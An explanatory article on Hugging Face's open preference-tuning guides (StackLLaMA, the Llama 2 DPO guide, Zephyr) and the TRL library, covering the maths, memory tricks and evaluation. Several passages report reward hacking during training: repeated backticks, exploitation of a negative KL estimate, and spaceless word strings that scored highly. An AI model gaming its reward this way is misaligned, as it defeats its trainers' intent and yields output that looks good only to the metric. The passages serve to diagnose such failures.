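# Hugging Face's open guides to preference tuning: StackLLaMA, DPO and Zephyr

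## The posts, the TRL library and the ideas they rely on

Hugging Face's guides to preference tuning are posts, training scripts, datasets and models that its staff published between April 2023 and January 2024. They let people outside the large AI laboratories train a pretrained language model to favour the kind of answer that people prefer. A pretrained language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Most of what the guides needed or produced is on Hugging Face's public hosting service for models and datasets, where anyone can download it.

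At the start of 2023, few people outside the major AI labs could do preference tuning. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had described the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in papers, but working open versions were scarce. In *Lecture 6* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that many groups were still struggling to reproduce it in May 2023. Most open models labelled "aligned" had only gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers.

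The core of the series is four publications. The first, *StackLLaMA* (2023), by Edward Beeching, Kashif Rasul, Younes Belkada and colleagues at Hugging Face, is a guide to RLHF in which a separate reward model scores answers and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm tunes the language model to score higher. Four months later, Rasul, Belkada and von Werra published *Fine-tune Llama 2 with DPO* (2023), which shows how to drop the reward model and train directly on comparisons between answers, using direct preference optimization (DPO). The company's H4 team then used DPO to build a chat model, Zephyr, and published the recipe in a code repository, the Alignment Handbook. The last post compared DPO with two related methods, identity preference optimization (IPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO).

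| Date | Work and authors | Base model | Data | Method | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2023 | *StackLLaMA*: Beeching, Rasul, Belkada, Tunstall, von Werra, Rajani, Lambert | LLaMA 7B | Stack Exchange answers, ranked by votes | SFT, reward model, PPO | Code, data, settings, training logs; adapter weights only |
| 8 August 2023 | *Fine-tune Llama 2 with DPO*: Rasul, Belkada, von Werra | Llama 2 7B | Stack Exchange answers, in pairs | SFT, DPO | Code, data, settings, training logs; full weights |
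| October–November 2023 | Zephyr 7B and the Alignment Handbook: H4 team | Mistral 7B | UltraChat 200k, UltraFeedback | SFT, DPO | Code, data, settings; full weights |
| January 2024 | *Preference Tuning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization Methods*: Hugging Face staff | Two 7B models | Preference pairs | DPO, IPO, KTO | Code and settings |

("7B" means seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Their trained values are its weights.)

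The last column matters because people use the word "reproducible" loosely. An outsider can fully reproduce a training run only if the code, data, weights and settings are all public. StackLLaMA's weights were not all public. Meta gave the original LLaMA only to people who applied for it, so Beeching and colleagues published just the small set of extra weights that their training had added. A reader had to get the rest from Meta and convert the files. For the August guide, the team could post a complete model, and the model card of Hugging Face's *Stack-Llama-2* names the dataset and links to the scripts. Zephyr had the fewest restrictions. Hugging Face released it under the MIT licence, which permits almost any reuse, and listed both training datasets on its card.

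### The order of the work

The guides start from a model that another organisation has already pretrained, because pretraining is far too expensive to repeat. Meta trained the LLaMA models on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, because a question can also plausibly be followed by more questions.

SFT comes next. Beeching and colleagues stress that the model still learns to predict the next token, exactly as in pretraining, but on text from the task at hand. They did this before the remaining steps because those work better on a model that is already good in the domain.

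The next step is to collect preference data, and the main obstacle was money. Lambert, Castricato, von Werra and a colleague wrote in Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, at the end of 2022, that a reward model typically needed about 50,000 labelled comparisons, more than academic laboratories could usually pay for. The only large public dataset for general-purpose language models came from Anthropic. None of the three models in the table relied on newly hired annotators. The two Stack Exchange guides took their preferences from votes that users of the site had already cast, and H4 trained Zephyr on AI feedback, meaning preference labels from another language model. Both methods are cheaper than asking people which answer they prefer, but any bias in the votes or in the labelling model enters the training data.

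The next step is preference tuning itself, by PPO, DPO or another method, followed by evaluation. The early guides cover evaluation only briefly. Beeching and colleagues told readers that they "must evaluate" a trained model against others and suggested ranking the outputs of different versions, but left this until after the tutorial. For Zephyr, H4 reported scores on MT-Bench, a test of 80 two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

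### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In the format that Rasul, Belkada and von Werra used, each record has only three fields, "prompt", "chosen" and "rejected". A record might hold a question about sorting a list in Python, an answer that got forty votes and an answer that got three. It doesn't record the size of that gap, so it would look the same if the votes had been five and four.

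According to Hugging Face's 2022 explainer, asking people to mark each answer out of ten gives noisy scores because people use the scale differently. Comparisons between answers are more consistent, but reinforcement learning requires a number for each answer, so the comparisons have to be converted into scores.

The guides do this with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

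P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the chosen answer scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people would pick the chosen answer roughly 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Lambert reaches the same expression by giving each answer a weight of e^r, where r is its score, and treating its share of the total weight as its chance of winning. With the scores above, the weights are about 4.48 and 1.65, and 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65) is again about 0.73. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by the chosen answer's weight gives the sigmoid of the score difference.

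Training uses the formula to estimate the unknown scores from the choices people made. The training code adjusts the scores until those choices become probable. In StackLLaMA, the scores come from a separate reward model. In DPO, they come from the probabilities that the language model itself gives to the two answers.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. A score of 1.5 has no meaning alone, and comparing scores across different prompts is risky. The formula also gives each answer one score for all annotators. If half of them like brief answers and half like thorough ones, the best it can do is score both kinds equally, even though no annotator is indifferent between them. Lambert and his co-authors list disagreement between annotators among the unsolved problems of RLHF, and changing the tuning algorithm does not remove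 it from the data.

### The reference model and the KL penalty

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and its errors matter more once a language model is trained to maximize its scores. Without a safeguard, the language model can end up writing gibberish that scores well. The usual safeguard is to keep a frozen copy of the language model from before preference tuning, called the reference model, and penalize the model being trained for moving away from it.

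Hugging Face explains the mechanism for RLHF. The model in training writes an answer, and the training code passes the answer through the reference model to get the probability it would have given each token. For each token, the code takes the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. If the model in training gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is about 0.69. If the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm is 0. The sum of these logarithms over an answer, averaged over many answers, estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The code multiplies this by a setting called beta and subtracts the result from the reward.

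A large beta keeps the tuned model close to where it started, so it may hardly improve, while a small one lets it drift, with the risk of gibberish again. The penalty measures only how far the model has moved, so it penalizes a change for the better as much as an equally large change for the worse. DPO has no reward model, but it keeps both the reference model and beta.

### The H4 team

Hugging Face formed H4 in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The name stands for "helpful, honest, harmless and huggy"; Anthropic was already using the first three words as its criteria for an assistant. Lewis Tunstall, one of its engineers, told TechCrunch that ChatGPT had prompted the team to ask what it would take "to replicate its capabilities with open source libraries and models". In a talk titled *recipes for training helpful chatbots*, a member of H4 similarly said that the team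 aimed to find out which datasets SFT and RLHF require and to turn the answer into a recipe.

By November 2023, H4 consisted of Tunstall and Beeching, according to TechCrunch's *Hugging Face has a two-person team developing ChatGPT-like AI models* (2023). More people than these two contributed to the guides. StackLLaMA has seven authors, and other groups at the company helped H4, including the one that tests models. The team could also use a cluster of more than 1,000 Nvidia A100 processors. Outsiders have the published code, data, weights and settings, but to repeat a recipe they will usually have to shrink it or rent hardware.

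Tunstall said that H4 did not charge for its tools but acknowledged that they fed into a paid programme in which Hugging Face advises companies on building their own AI systems. Beeching said the purpose was to empower the open AI community by releasing training code and datasets. H4 put the source code and data for Zephyr into the Alignment Handbook that month, and on the team's page, Hugging Face still directs readers there for the code.

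### TRL, the library under the guides

All of these works use TRL, short for Transformers Reinforcement Learning, a free library for training models after pretraining. Leandro von Werra is its first listed author, and its code dates from early 2020 or before, well ahead of ChatGPT. At the end of 2022 it was mainly a tool for tuning language models with PPO. For larger models, a group called CarperAI had made an expanded version, TRLX, which could handle 33 billion parameters. Hugging Face expanded the library during 2023. An older README for *TRL* describes a "full stack" from SFT through reward modelling to PPO, and DPO had been added by the time of the August guide.

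The library's basic unit is the trainer, a ready-made program for one training method. The user supplies a model, a dataset in the right format and some settings, then calls the command "train". The trainer splits the data into batches, computes how wrong the model is on each, and updates the weights. In the examples on the package page of Hugging Face's *TRL*, a DPO run takes fewer than ten lines of code. A drawback of this brevity is that a beginner can start a run without ever looking at beta, because the trainer fills in a default.

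TRL relies mostly on other Hugging Face libraries. Transformers loads the model and provides a general-purpose trainer, and each TRL trainer is a light wrapper around that trainer. As Schmid notes in *How to align open LLMs in 2025 with DPO & and synthetic data*, the DPO trainer therefore inherits the ability to log results and save intermediate versions. Accelerate spreads the work over several processors. PEFT, for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, makes large models fit on modest hardware, chiefly through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Those matrices are the "adapter weights" that the StackLLaMA team was free to publish.

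### Where TRL stands now

Version 1.0 of TRL came out on 31 March 2026. In its announcement, *TRL v1.0* (2026), Hugging Face reported more than 75 training methods and 3 million downloads a month, compared with about 371,000 for torchtune, the nearest rival in its comparison. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use TRL, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly and other popular tools built on TRL, such as Unsloth and Axolotl, install it as well. TRL had 17,800 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of interest among programmers, compared with 20,200 for veRL and 69,000 for LLaMA-Factory.

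The new version divides the library into a stable part and an experimental part. Hugging Face promises to follow the usual rules of version numbering for the stable part, so that an update does not silently break a user's code, but makes no such promise for the experimental part. Whether a method is promoted to the stable part depends on how heavily people use it relative to how much work it takes to maintain, so "stable" describes the software and not how well the method trains a model.

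Of the methods in the 2023–24 guides, DPO, SFT and reward modelling were in the stable part from the start. PPO, the main method in StackLLaMA, was missing from the list of stable trainers, though the library still offered it. KTO was experimental in March and next in line for promotion. It has since moved up. In version 1.11.0, users import the KTO trainer from the main package, where the stable trainers are, and Hugging Face's introductory examples include KTO and DPO but not PPO. The newest release listed in the package's history is 1.12.0.

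Hugging Face spread the breaking changes that led to TRL 1.0 over earlier releases, so the guides' scripts from 2023 may well fail on a current installation. A reproducible release therefore has to state the TRL version along with its other settings.

The company says so much changed because the field reorganised itself twice. In the PPO period, a training system seemed to need a reference model, a learned reward model and a loop in which the language model kept producing fresh answers to score. DPO and related methods removed the need for the reward model and the loop in preference tuning. Researchers then turned to tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a short program can check whether an answer is right. Methods such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, brought back the loop, often with a checking program in place of the reward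 model.

The outline is fair, but the succession was less clean than it suggests. Developers can use a program to check a sum or run code, but they still need preferences from people or another model to judge whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful. TRL's stable list reflects this, with DPO and reward modelling alongside GRPO.

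## Training with a reward model: StackLLaMA

The StackLLaMA guide shows how to apply every stage of RLHF to Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The training data is questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network that includes the programming site Stack Overflow.

### From votes to preference pairs

Hugging Face chose Stack Exchange because each answer comes with a vote count and a label showing whether the questioner accepted it. The team combined the two into one score:

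score = round(log2(1 + upvotes)) + a

An answer's score is log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the answer was accepted. An answer with a negative vote count gets −1. An accepted answer with 40 upvotes scores 6, because log2(41) is about 5.36, which rounds to 5, and acceptance adds 1. An unaccepted answer to the same question with 3 upvotes scores log2(4) = 2, so the two form a preference pair with the first as the chosen answer.

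Because the score is logarithmic, each further point takes about twice as many votes. Acceptance adds one point, so an accepted answer with 3 upvotes scores 3, the same as an unaccepted one with 7. Rounding makes the scores cruder, so answers with 10 and 6 upvotes tie at 3 and make no pair, while answers with 5 and 4 score 3 and 2 and do make one.

The formula comes from Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They made 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, but used them only to warm up preference models that they then fine-tuned on other preference data. They also suspected that a model trained on rankings alone tends to pick up trivial features, such as text length. In StackLLaMA the votes are the only preference data, so no later stage corrects what the reward model learns from them.

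A question with n answers yields up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five answers can give 10 pairs and twenty can give 190. The team sampled at most ten pairs per question so that a few popular questions would not dominate the dataset. They also converted the HTML to Markdown, a plain-text format. The resulting dataset, *StackExchange Paired*, contains between 10 million and 100 million pairs. Hugging Face used it again for the Llama 2 guide, and PyTorch's torchtune library includes a loader for it called *stack_exchange_paired_dataset*.

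Votes are an imperfect measure of which answer people prefer. Stanford researchers who built a similar dataset from Reddit warned that early comments collect more votes because more people see them. When comparing two comments, they therefore counted one as preferred only if it was newer and still had the higher score. Hugging Face lists no such correction among its processing steps. The Stanford group also noted that a high visible score attracts further votes, and that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. All three problems could plausibly affect Stack Exchange, where scores are also public.

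### Fitting the model into memory

In the guide's memory estimate, each parameter takes 2 bytes in the bf16 number format, and Adam, the usual algorithm for updating weights, needs about 8 more for its running averages. That makes 70 GB for 7 billion parameters. The Nvidia A100, the data-centre processor that the team used, has at most 80 GB, which must also hold the intermediate values that the model computes for each batch. The estimate omits the gradients, the corrections computed for each parameter, which would add 14 GB at 2 bytes each. Ordinary training therefore does not fit on one A100.

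Hugging Face made training fit in memory with two changes. Storing the frozen weights in 8 bits reduces them to one byte each, or 7 GB in total. LoRA removes most of the optimizer's memory use, because Adam needs running averages only for the parameters it updates. An attention matrix in LLaMA 7B is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, which the team chose for SFT, LoRA keeps this matrix frozen and trains two smaller matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together they have 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many as the original matrix.

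The team's rule of thumb is that the whole setup needs 1.2 to 1.4 GB of memory per billion parameters, depending on batch size and text length. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 8.4 to 9.8 GB, which fits on a good gaming card.

On this basis the team wrote that anyone could run the example on a single GPU (graphics processor). That is reasonable in terms of memory, but training on one card would be slow. Their PPO run took 20 hours on 24 A100s, or 480 GPU-hours. They also got decent results after about 20 hours on eight A100s, which would still take nearly a week on one card. Training the reward model took a few more hours on eight A100s.

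Work by a university-led team is better evidence that small groups could do this. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and PPO models on the same Stack Exchange data, using LLaMA 7B, LoRA and TRL. Each experiment ran on two workstation-class GPUs. The reward model took about 6 hours to train, and a PPO run took about 16 hours (32 GPU-hours).

These figures cover only the successful run. Hugging Face said its demonstration model came after "many experiments, failed runs and hyper-parameter sweeps", but did not say how many hours those took. Such a search can take far more GPU time than the final run. For example, the open-source project Open Assistant put its reward-model training at 9,213 A100-hours in a draft report on Weights & Biases, a service for logging training runs.

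### Supervised fine-tuning on packed text

The Stack Exchange data contains more than 10 million examples, so the team used only a subset for SFT and trained for a few thousand steps. Answers vary in length, and the usual way to batch them is to pad the short ones, which uses computing time without teaching the model anything. Hugging Face instead packed the text, joining many examples into one long stream with a special token at the end of each, then cutting the stream into pieces that fill the model's context window. Every token then contributes to training. Packing cuts some examples in the middle, however, so the team suggested ordinary batches for anyone with little data.

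After SFT, the team merged the LoRA matrices into the original weights and used the resulting model as the starting point for both the reward model and PPO. They used the same template, "Question:" followed by "Answer:", in every stage.

### The reward model

PPO needs a score for every answer the model writes, and people could not read and rate them all quickly enough. The reward model stands in for them. It is the fine-tuned LLaMA with a new output that produces one number for a question and answer, where the original produced probabilities for the next token. For each preference pair, the training code computes the loss

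loss = −log sigmoid(r_j − r_k)

where r_j is the score of the chosen answer and r_k that of the rejected one. This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability. If the chosen answer is ahead by 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are equal it is 0.69, and if the chosen answer is behind by 1 it is 1.31. Each update raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one, and the push is strongest where the model has the order most wrong.

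Hugging Face trained the reward model on 100,000 pairs of answers in a single pass and tested it on 50,000 others. The model gave the chosen answer the higher score in 67% of the test pairs. The team admitted that this sounds low, but argued that the task is hard even for human annotators.

Always picking the longer answer, whatever it contains, is a fairer baseline for a reward model than guessing, which would give 50% accuracy. Singhal and colleagues found that this rule is right for 59.6% of the Stack Exchange pairs, while their own reward model reached 70%. Their model therefore learned something beyond length, though less than a comparison with guessing suggests. When they balanced the training pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, accuracy fell to 61.9%.

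The reward model's 67% accuracy is also an average over answers that people wrote. During PPO, the reward model scores text from a language model that is being trained to raise those scores, and its accuracy on human answers is weak evidence of how well it will score that text.

### The PPO loop

Each round of PPO has three steps. The language model writes answers to a batch of questions, the reward model scores them, and the PPO algorithm updates the language model. The quantity it tries to raise is

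R(x, y) = r(x, y) − beta × KL(x, y)

where x is the question, y the answer, r the reward model's score and KL the estimated distance from the reference model. If an answer scores 2.0, its KL estimate is 5 and beta is 0.1, its reward is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5.

PPO compares each reward with a prediction of how well the model would do at that point. It raises the probability of the tokens in answers that did better than predicted and lowers it for tokens in answers that did worse. It also removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round, commonly 20%, because the answers in a batch came from the model before the update and don't reliably show how a very different model would do.

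The training loop normally needs several large models in memory. Hugging Face reduced this by having the model in training and the reference model share one frozen 8-bit copy of the SFT weights. The two models differ only in the LoRA matrices added for training, so running the shared copy without them gives the reference model's probabilities. The average reward levelled off after about 1,000 steps.

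### Failures during training

The StackLLaMA guide also describes three problems the team ran into. In one, the reward suddenly jumped, and when the team read the model's answers, they found mostly three backticks, the mark for a code block, repeated over and over. Answers with code tend to rank higher on Stack Exchange, so the reward model gave the backticks a high score, and PPO exploited this. According to Hugging Face, this happened fairly rarely, and the KL penalty should generally counteract it.

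The reward curve cannot reveal such a failure, because the exploit raises the reward. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for TRL recommends reading sample outputs and tracking the average reward alongside the KL divergence, which should ideally stay between 0 and 10. Earlier versions of TRL, including 0.11.4, could also adjust beta during the run, raising it when the divergence went above a target and lowering it when the divergence fell below. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that TRL's developers have since removed this controller, and that open-instruct, another training library, fixes beta at 0.05.

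The next failure shows up in the logs as a negative KL divergence, which should be impossible. TRL estimates the divergence from the tokens in the generated answers. The estimate can be negative for a single answer, but the average is positive as long as tokens are sampled from the model's own probabilities. Some generation settings break that condition. For example, a minimum length can forbid the token that ends an answer. The model in training can then put 90% of its probability on the forbidden token without being penalized, leaving 10% for everything else. A word to which the reference model gives 0.45 might get only 0.05. The logarithm of 0.05/0.45 is about −2.2, so with a beta of 0.1 the penalty actually raises the reward by 0.22 for that word, and by 4.4 over twenty such words.

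PPO optimizes this bonus like any other reward, and Hugging Face warns that it is often easier to increase than the reward model's score. Padding after finished answers can cause the same problem, as can top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens. The remedy is to generate text with no minimum length and no top-k or similar filter.

The remaining problem was that the loss occasionally spiked, which could cause further instability. The team could not explain or fix the spikes, and promised to add solutions to TRL as it found them. A spike alone is hard to interpret, since the loss in reinforcement learning can fluctuate while the model improves.

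### How open and how well tested the pipeline was

Hugging Face's *2023, year of open LLMs* (2023) gives reproducible research as the first reason for favouring open models. StackLLaMA was close to fully reproducible. LLaMA's licence prevented the release of the full weights, and the model card by Beeching, Belkada and colleagues (2023), *Llama-se-rl-peft*, covers only the adapter. But a reader with access to the base model could repeat every stage with the published scripts, data and settings.

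The guide's larger gap is in evaluation. It includes the reward model's accuracy, a rising reward curve and a sample answer that the team called coherent, but it doesn't compare the PPO model with the SFT model it started from. Readers therefore can't tell whether the most expensive stage improved the answers. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL* refers readers to the blog post for the evaluation, but the post leaves the evaluation to readers.

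Singhal and colleagues supplied the missing comparison with their own models. They used 500 held-out questions and a set of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. The annotators preferred the PPO model's answers to the SFT model's 58% of the time. The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / 250 − 1|

The length-based reward is highest for an answer of exactly 250 tokens. The model trained on it beat the SFT model 59% of the time. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers, with no further training, won 57% of the time. By this test, the reward model gave PPO no advantage over a length target.

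Length does not explain all of the gain in reward on Stack Exchange. When the researchers compared answers of similar length, about 53% of the gain remained, against 2% on another question-answering dataset. The simulated annotators may also favour long answers, which would inflate the results for all three methods. The most encouraging result came from balancing the reward model's training data by length. PPO with this reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 for standard PPO, and the annotators preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. The length-balanced model had scored worse on held-out pairs, which suggests that part of the usual accuracy comes from a preference for length that is harmful in PPO.

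Who cast these votes also matters. On the card for the reward model, *Llama-se-rm-peft*, the Hugging Face team notes that most respondents to Stack Overflow's 2022 survey were White or European men aged 25 to 34. The team also advises users to check answers against other sources and warns that the model may copy training text word for word.

### A fuller reproduction in 2024

Two members of the StackLLaMA team, Rasul and Tunstall, later helped test PPO much more systematically. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce a 2020 study in which OpenAI trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. They chose this task because summaries are short, quick to generate and easier to judge than general answers. OpenAI had collected the preference labels by asking people to compare summaries.

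The team trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on machines with eight H100 GPUs. They used the same learning rate for SFT, the reward model and PPO, and repeated every run with four random seeds so that the results wouldn't depend on one lucky run. Pythia's weights are public, which let the team release complete models along with the code and logs, including logs of failed runs.

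Much of the paper concerns small choices that can spoil a run without being noticed. The reward model learns to score an answer only at its end token, so its scores for unfinished answers are meaningless. The team's code gives such answers a fixed reward of −1, which also discourages rambling. Using the end token as padding causes another problem, because the SFT code ignores padding and the model therefore never learns to stop.

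| Model size | Reward model's accuracy on human labels | Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | about 40% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 76.7% |

Even the largest reward model scored only about two points above StackLLaMA's 67%, though on different data, and it was good enough for PPO to work. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. PPO lengthened the summaries here too, but the PPO models still beat the SFT models when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length. The result shows that open tools can make PPO work on a narrow task with human labels. It is weaker evidence for StackLLaMA's recipe, which used votes and covered a much wider range of questions.

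The KL penalty also did not always stop the 1B models from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. In two of the runs the divergence reached about 50 and 85, and the models wrote strings of words with no spaces between them. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. Yet these runs earned a higher total reward than the other 1B runs, even after the penalty was subtracted. Beta was 0.05, so a divergence of 85 reduced the reward by only 4.25 points, and the reward model's mistaken scores more than made up for that. Someone watching only the total reward would have kept the two worst models, but their KL divergence was far outside the range of 0 to 10 that Hugging Face recommends.

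## Training without a reward model: the Llama 2 guide and Zephyr

Unlike StackLLaMA, the Llama 2 guide and Zephyr use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a reward model nor PPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that training with an ordinary loss function can optimize the same objective as PPO, reward minus a KL penalty, without reinforcement learning.

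### Deriving the loss

The derivation has three steps. It begins with the model that would do best if the reward of every answer were known. That model is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted:

p_best(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r its reward and p_ref the reference model's probability. Z(x) is the sum of the reweighted probabilities of all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose only two answers are possible, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With a beta of 1, the weights are 0.5 × e ≈ 1.36 and 0.5, so Z is about 1.86 and the best model gives the answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. With a beta of 0.5, the model can move further from the reference, and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12.

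Lambert shows why no other model can do better than the reweighted model. The reward minus the penalty equals a constant minus beta times the KL divergence between the model in training and the reweighted model. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models match.

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because the sum covers every text the model could write. The next step is to take logarithms and solve for the reward:

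r(x, y) = beta × log(p_best(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)) + beta × log Z(x)

In the example with a beta of 1, log(0.73 / 0.5) is about 0.38 and log Z is about 0.62, which add up to the original reward of 1. If a model is the best one for some reward, its probabilities therefore determine that reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last step is to put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the Z terms cancel. What remains is a loss that a program can compute:

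loss = −log sigmoid(beta × (log ratio of chosen − log ratio of rejected))

An answer's log ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the reference model. If the log ratios are +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one, the model now gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times its original probability and the rejected one about 0.37 times. With a beta of 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Since sigmoid(0.3) is about 0.57, the loss is about 0.55. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69.

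As with StackLLaMA's reward model, updates are largest for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Each pair's update is weighted by sigmoid(−margin), which is 0.43 for this pair but 0.95 for a pair with a margin of −3. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. Log ratios of −2 and −5 give the same margin of 0.3 and the same loss as before, although the chosen answer is now only about 0.14 times as likely as it was. Such drops are common in practice. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the current documentation for the method in TRL, DPO usually works by making rejected answers less likely rather than making chosen ones more likely. The lost probability has to go to other texts, which may not appear in the data.

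Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Their evidence on general dialogue was weaker. They could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat its own base model, so they instead compared DPO with using a reward model to pick the best of 128 answers.

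### The Llama 2 guide

Rasul, Belkada and von Werra brought DPO to Hugging Face's users in August 2023, with a trainer that Rasul had contributed to TRL. Their guide keeps StackLLaMA's SFT stage and vote-based preference pairs but drops the reward model and the PPO loop. Hugging Face took the SFT and DPO examples from different parts of the dataset and used the SFT model as the reference model.

DPO avoids some of StackLLaMA's failures. The model generates no text during DPO training, so generation settings cannot produce a negative KL estimate, and there is no separate reward model to exploit. The biases in the votes remain, including any tendency for longer answers to win.

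The guide also reduces memory use by training only LoRA matrices and storing the frozen weights in 4 bits, half of what StackLLaMA used. At that precision, 7 billion weights take about 3.5 GB. DPO also needs probabilities from the reference model, but that model never changes. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore suggests computing its probabilities for the whole dataset in advance, which cuts peak memory by about half.

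Four numbers in the training log show whether the loss is having its intended effect. The trainer defines an answer's reward as beta times its log ratio, so the pair in the worked example has a chosen reward of 0.2 and a rejected reward of −0.1. The log gives the average chosen reward, the average rejected reward, the average margin between them, and the accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the chosen answer has the higher reward. Margin and accuracy should rise. The rewards themselves may fall, which *RLHF progress*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes as normal.

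None of these numbers measures the quality of new answers. Hugging Face's card for the finished model gives no benchmark scores or comparison with the SFT model, so it does not show whether DPO improved the answers.

### The Zephyr recipe

*Zephyr* provided evidence of that kind in October 2023. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, which they considered the strongest pretrained model of its size.

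For SFT, the Zephyr team used UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5. They first trained on all of it, but the resulting model made capitalization mistakes and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team then corrected the capitalization, which was wrong in about 5% of the data, and filtered out unhelpful replies, leaving about 200,000 conversations.

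The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, written by various models. GPT-4 had rated every answer on criteria such as honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed the instruction. H4 took the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. The team preferred this to always rejecting the worst answer because it makes the pairs more varied and the two answers in each pair harder to tell apart. Some pairs therefore have very similar ratings, but DPO doesn't take the size of the difference into account.

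H4 trained the final model for one epoch on the SFT data and three on the DPO data, with a beta of 0.1. It updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. Its runs typically took 2 to 4 hours on 16 A100s, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for StackLLaMA's PPO run. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ and H4's figure excludes GPT-4's ratings of some 256,000 answers, which UltraFeedback's creators had already paid for.

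### Zephyr against Llama 2 Chat 70B

Based on MT-Bench scores, H4 claimed that Zephyr beat Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with a large amount of human feedback. The team also reported results on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of an older OpenAI model, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | MT-Bench (1–10) | AlpacaEval (% wins) | MMLU (%) |
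|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 7.34 | 90.6 | 61.4 |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 6.84 | – | 55.4 |
| Xwin-LM 7B (trained with PPO) | 6.19 | 87.8 | 50.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 6.86 | 92.7 | 69.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.94 | 89.4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 95.3 | – |

Zephyr scored higher than Llama 2 Chat 70B on MT-Bench and two points lower on AlpacaEval, a gap small enough to be chance. On MMLU it was more than eight points behind. Tunstall and colleagues also acknowledged that Zephyr was much worse than the proprietary models at mathematics and coding. The scores support the narrower claim that a cheap recipe could make a 7B model about as good as Llama 2 Chat 70B at giving conversational answers that GPT-4 rates highly, but they do not show that it matched the larger model's knowledge.

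### What each stage contributed

To separate the effects of SFT and DPO, H4 trained Mistral 7B in four ways, going through the data once at each stage.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (% wins) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then more SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |

DPO without SFT failed badly. The team read the outputs and found that the model had not learned the chat format and kept printing the markers that separate speakers. DPO can only shift probabilities between answers, so it does little for a model that has never learned to hold a conversation.

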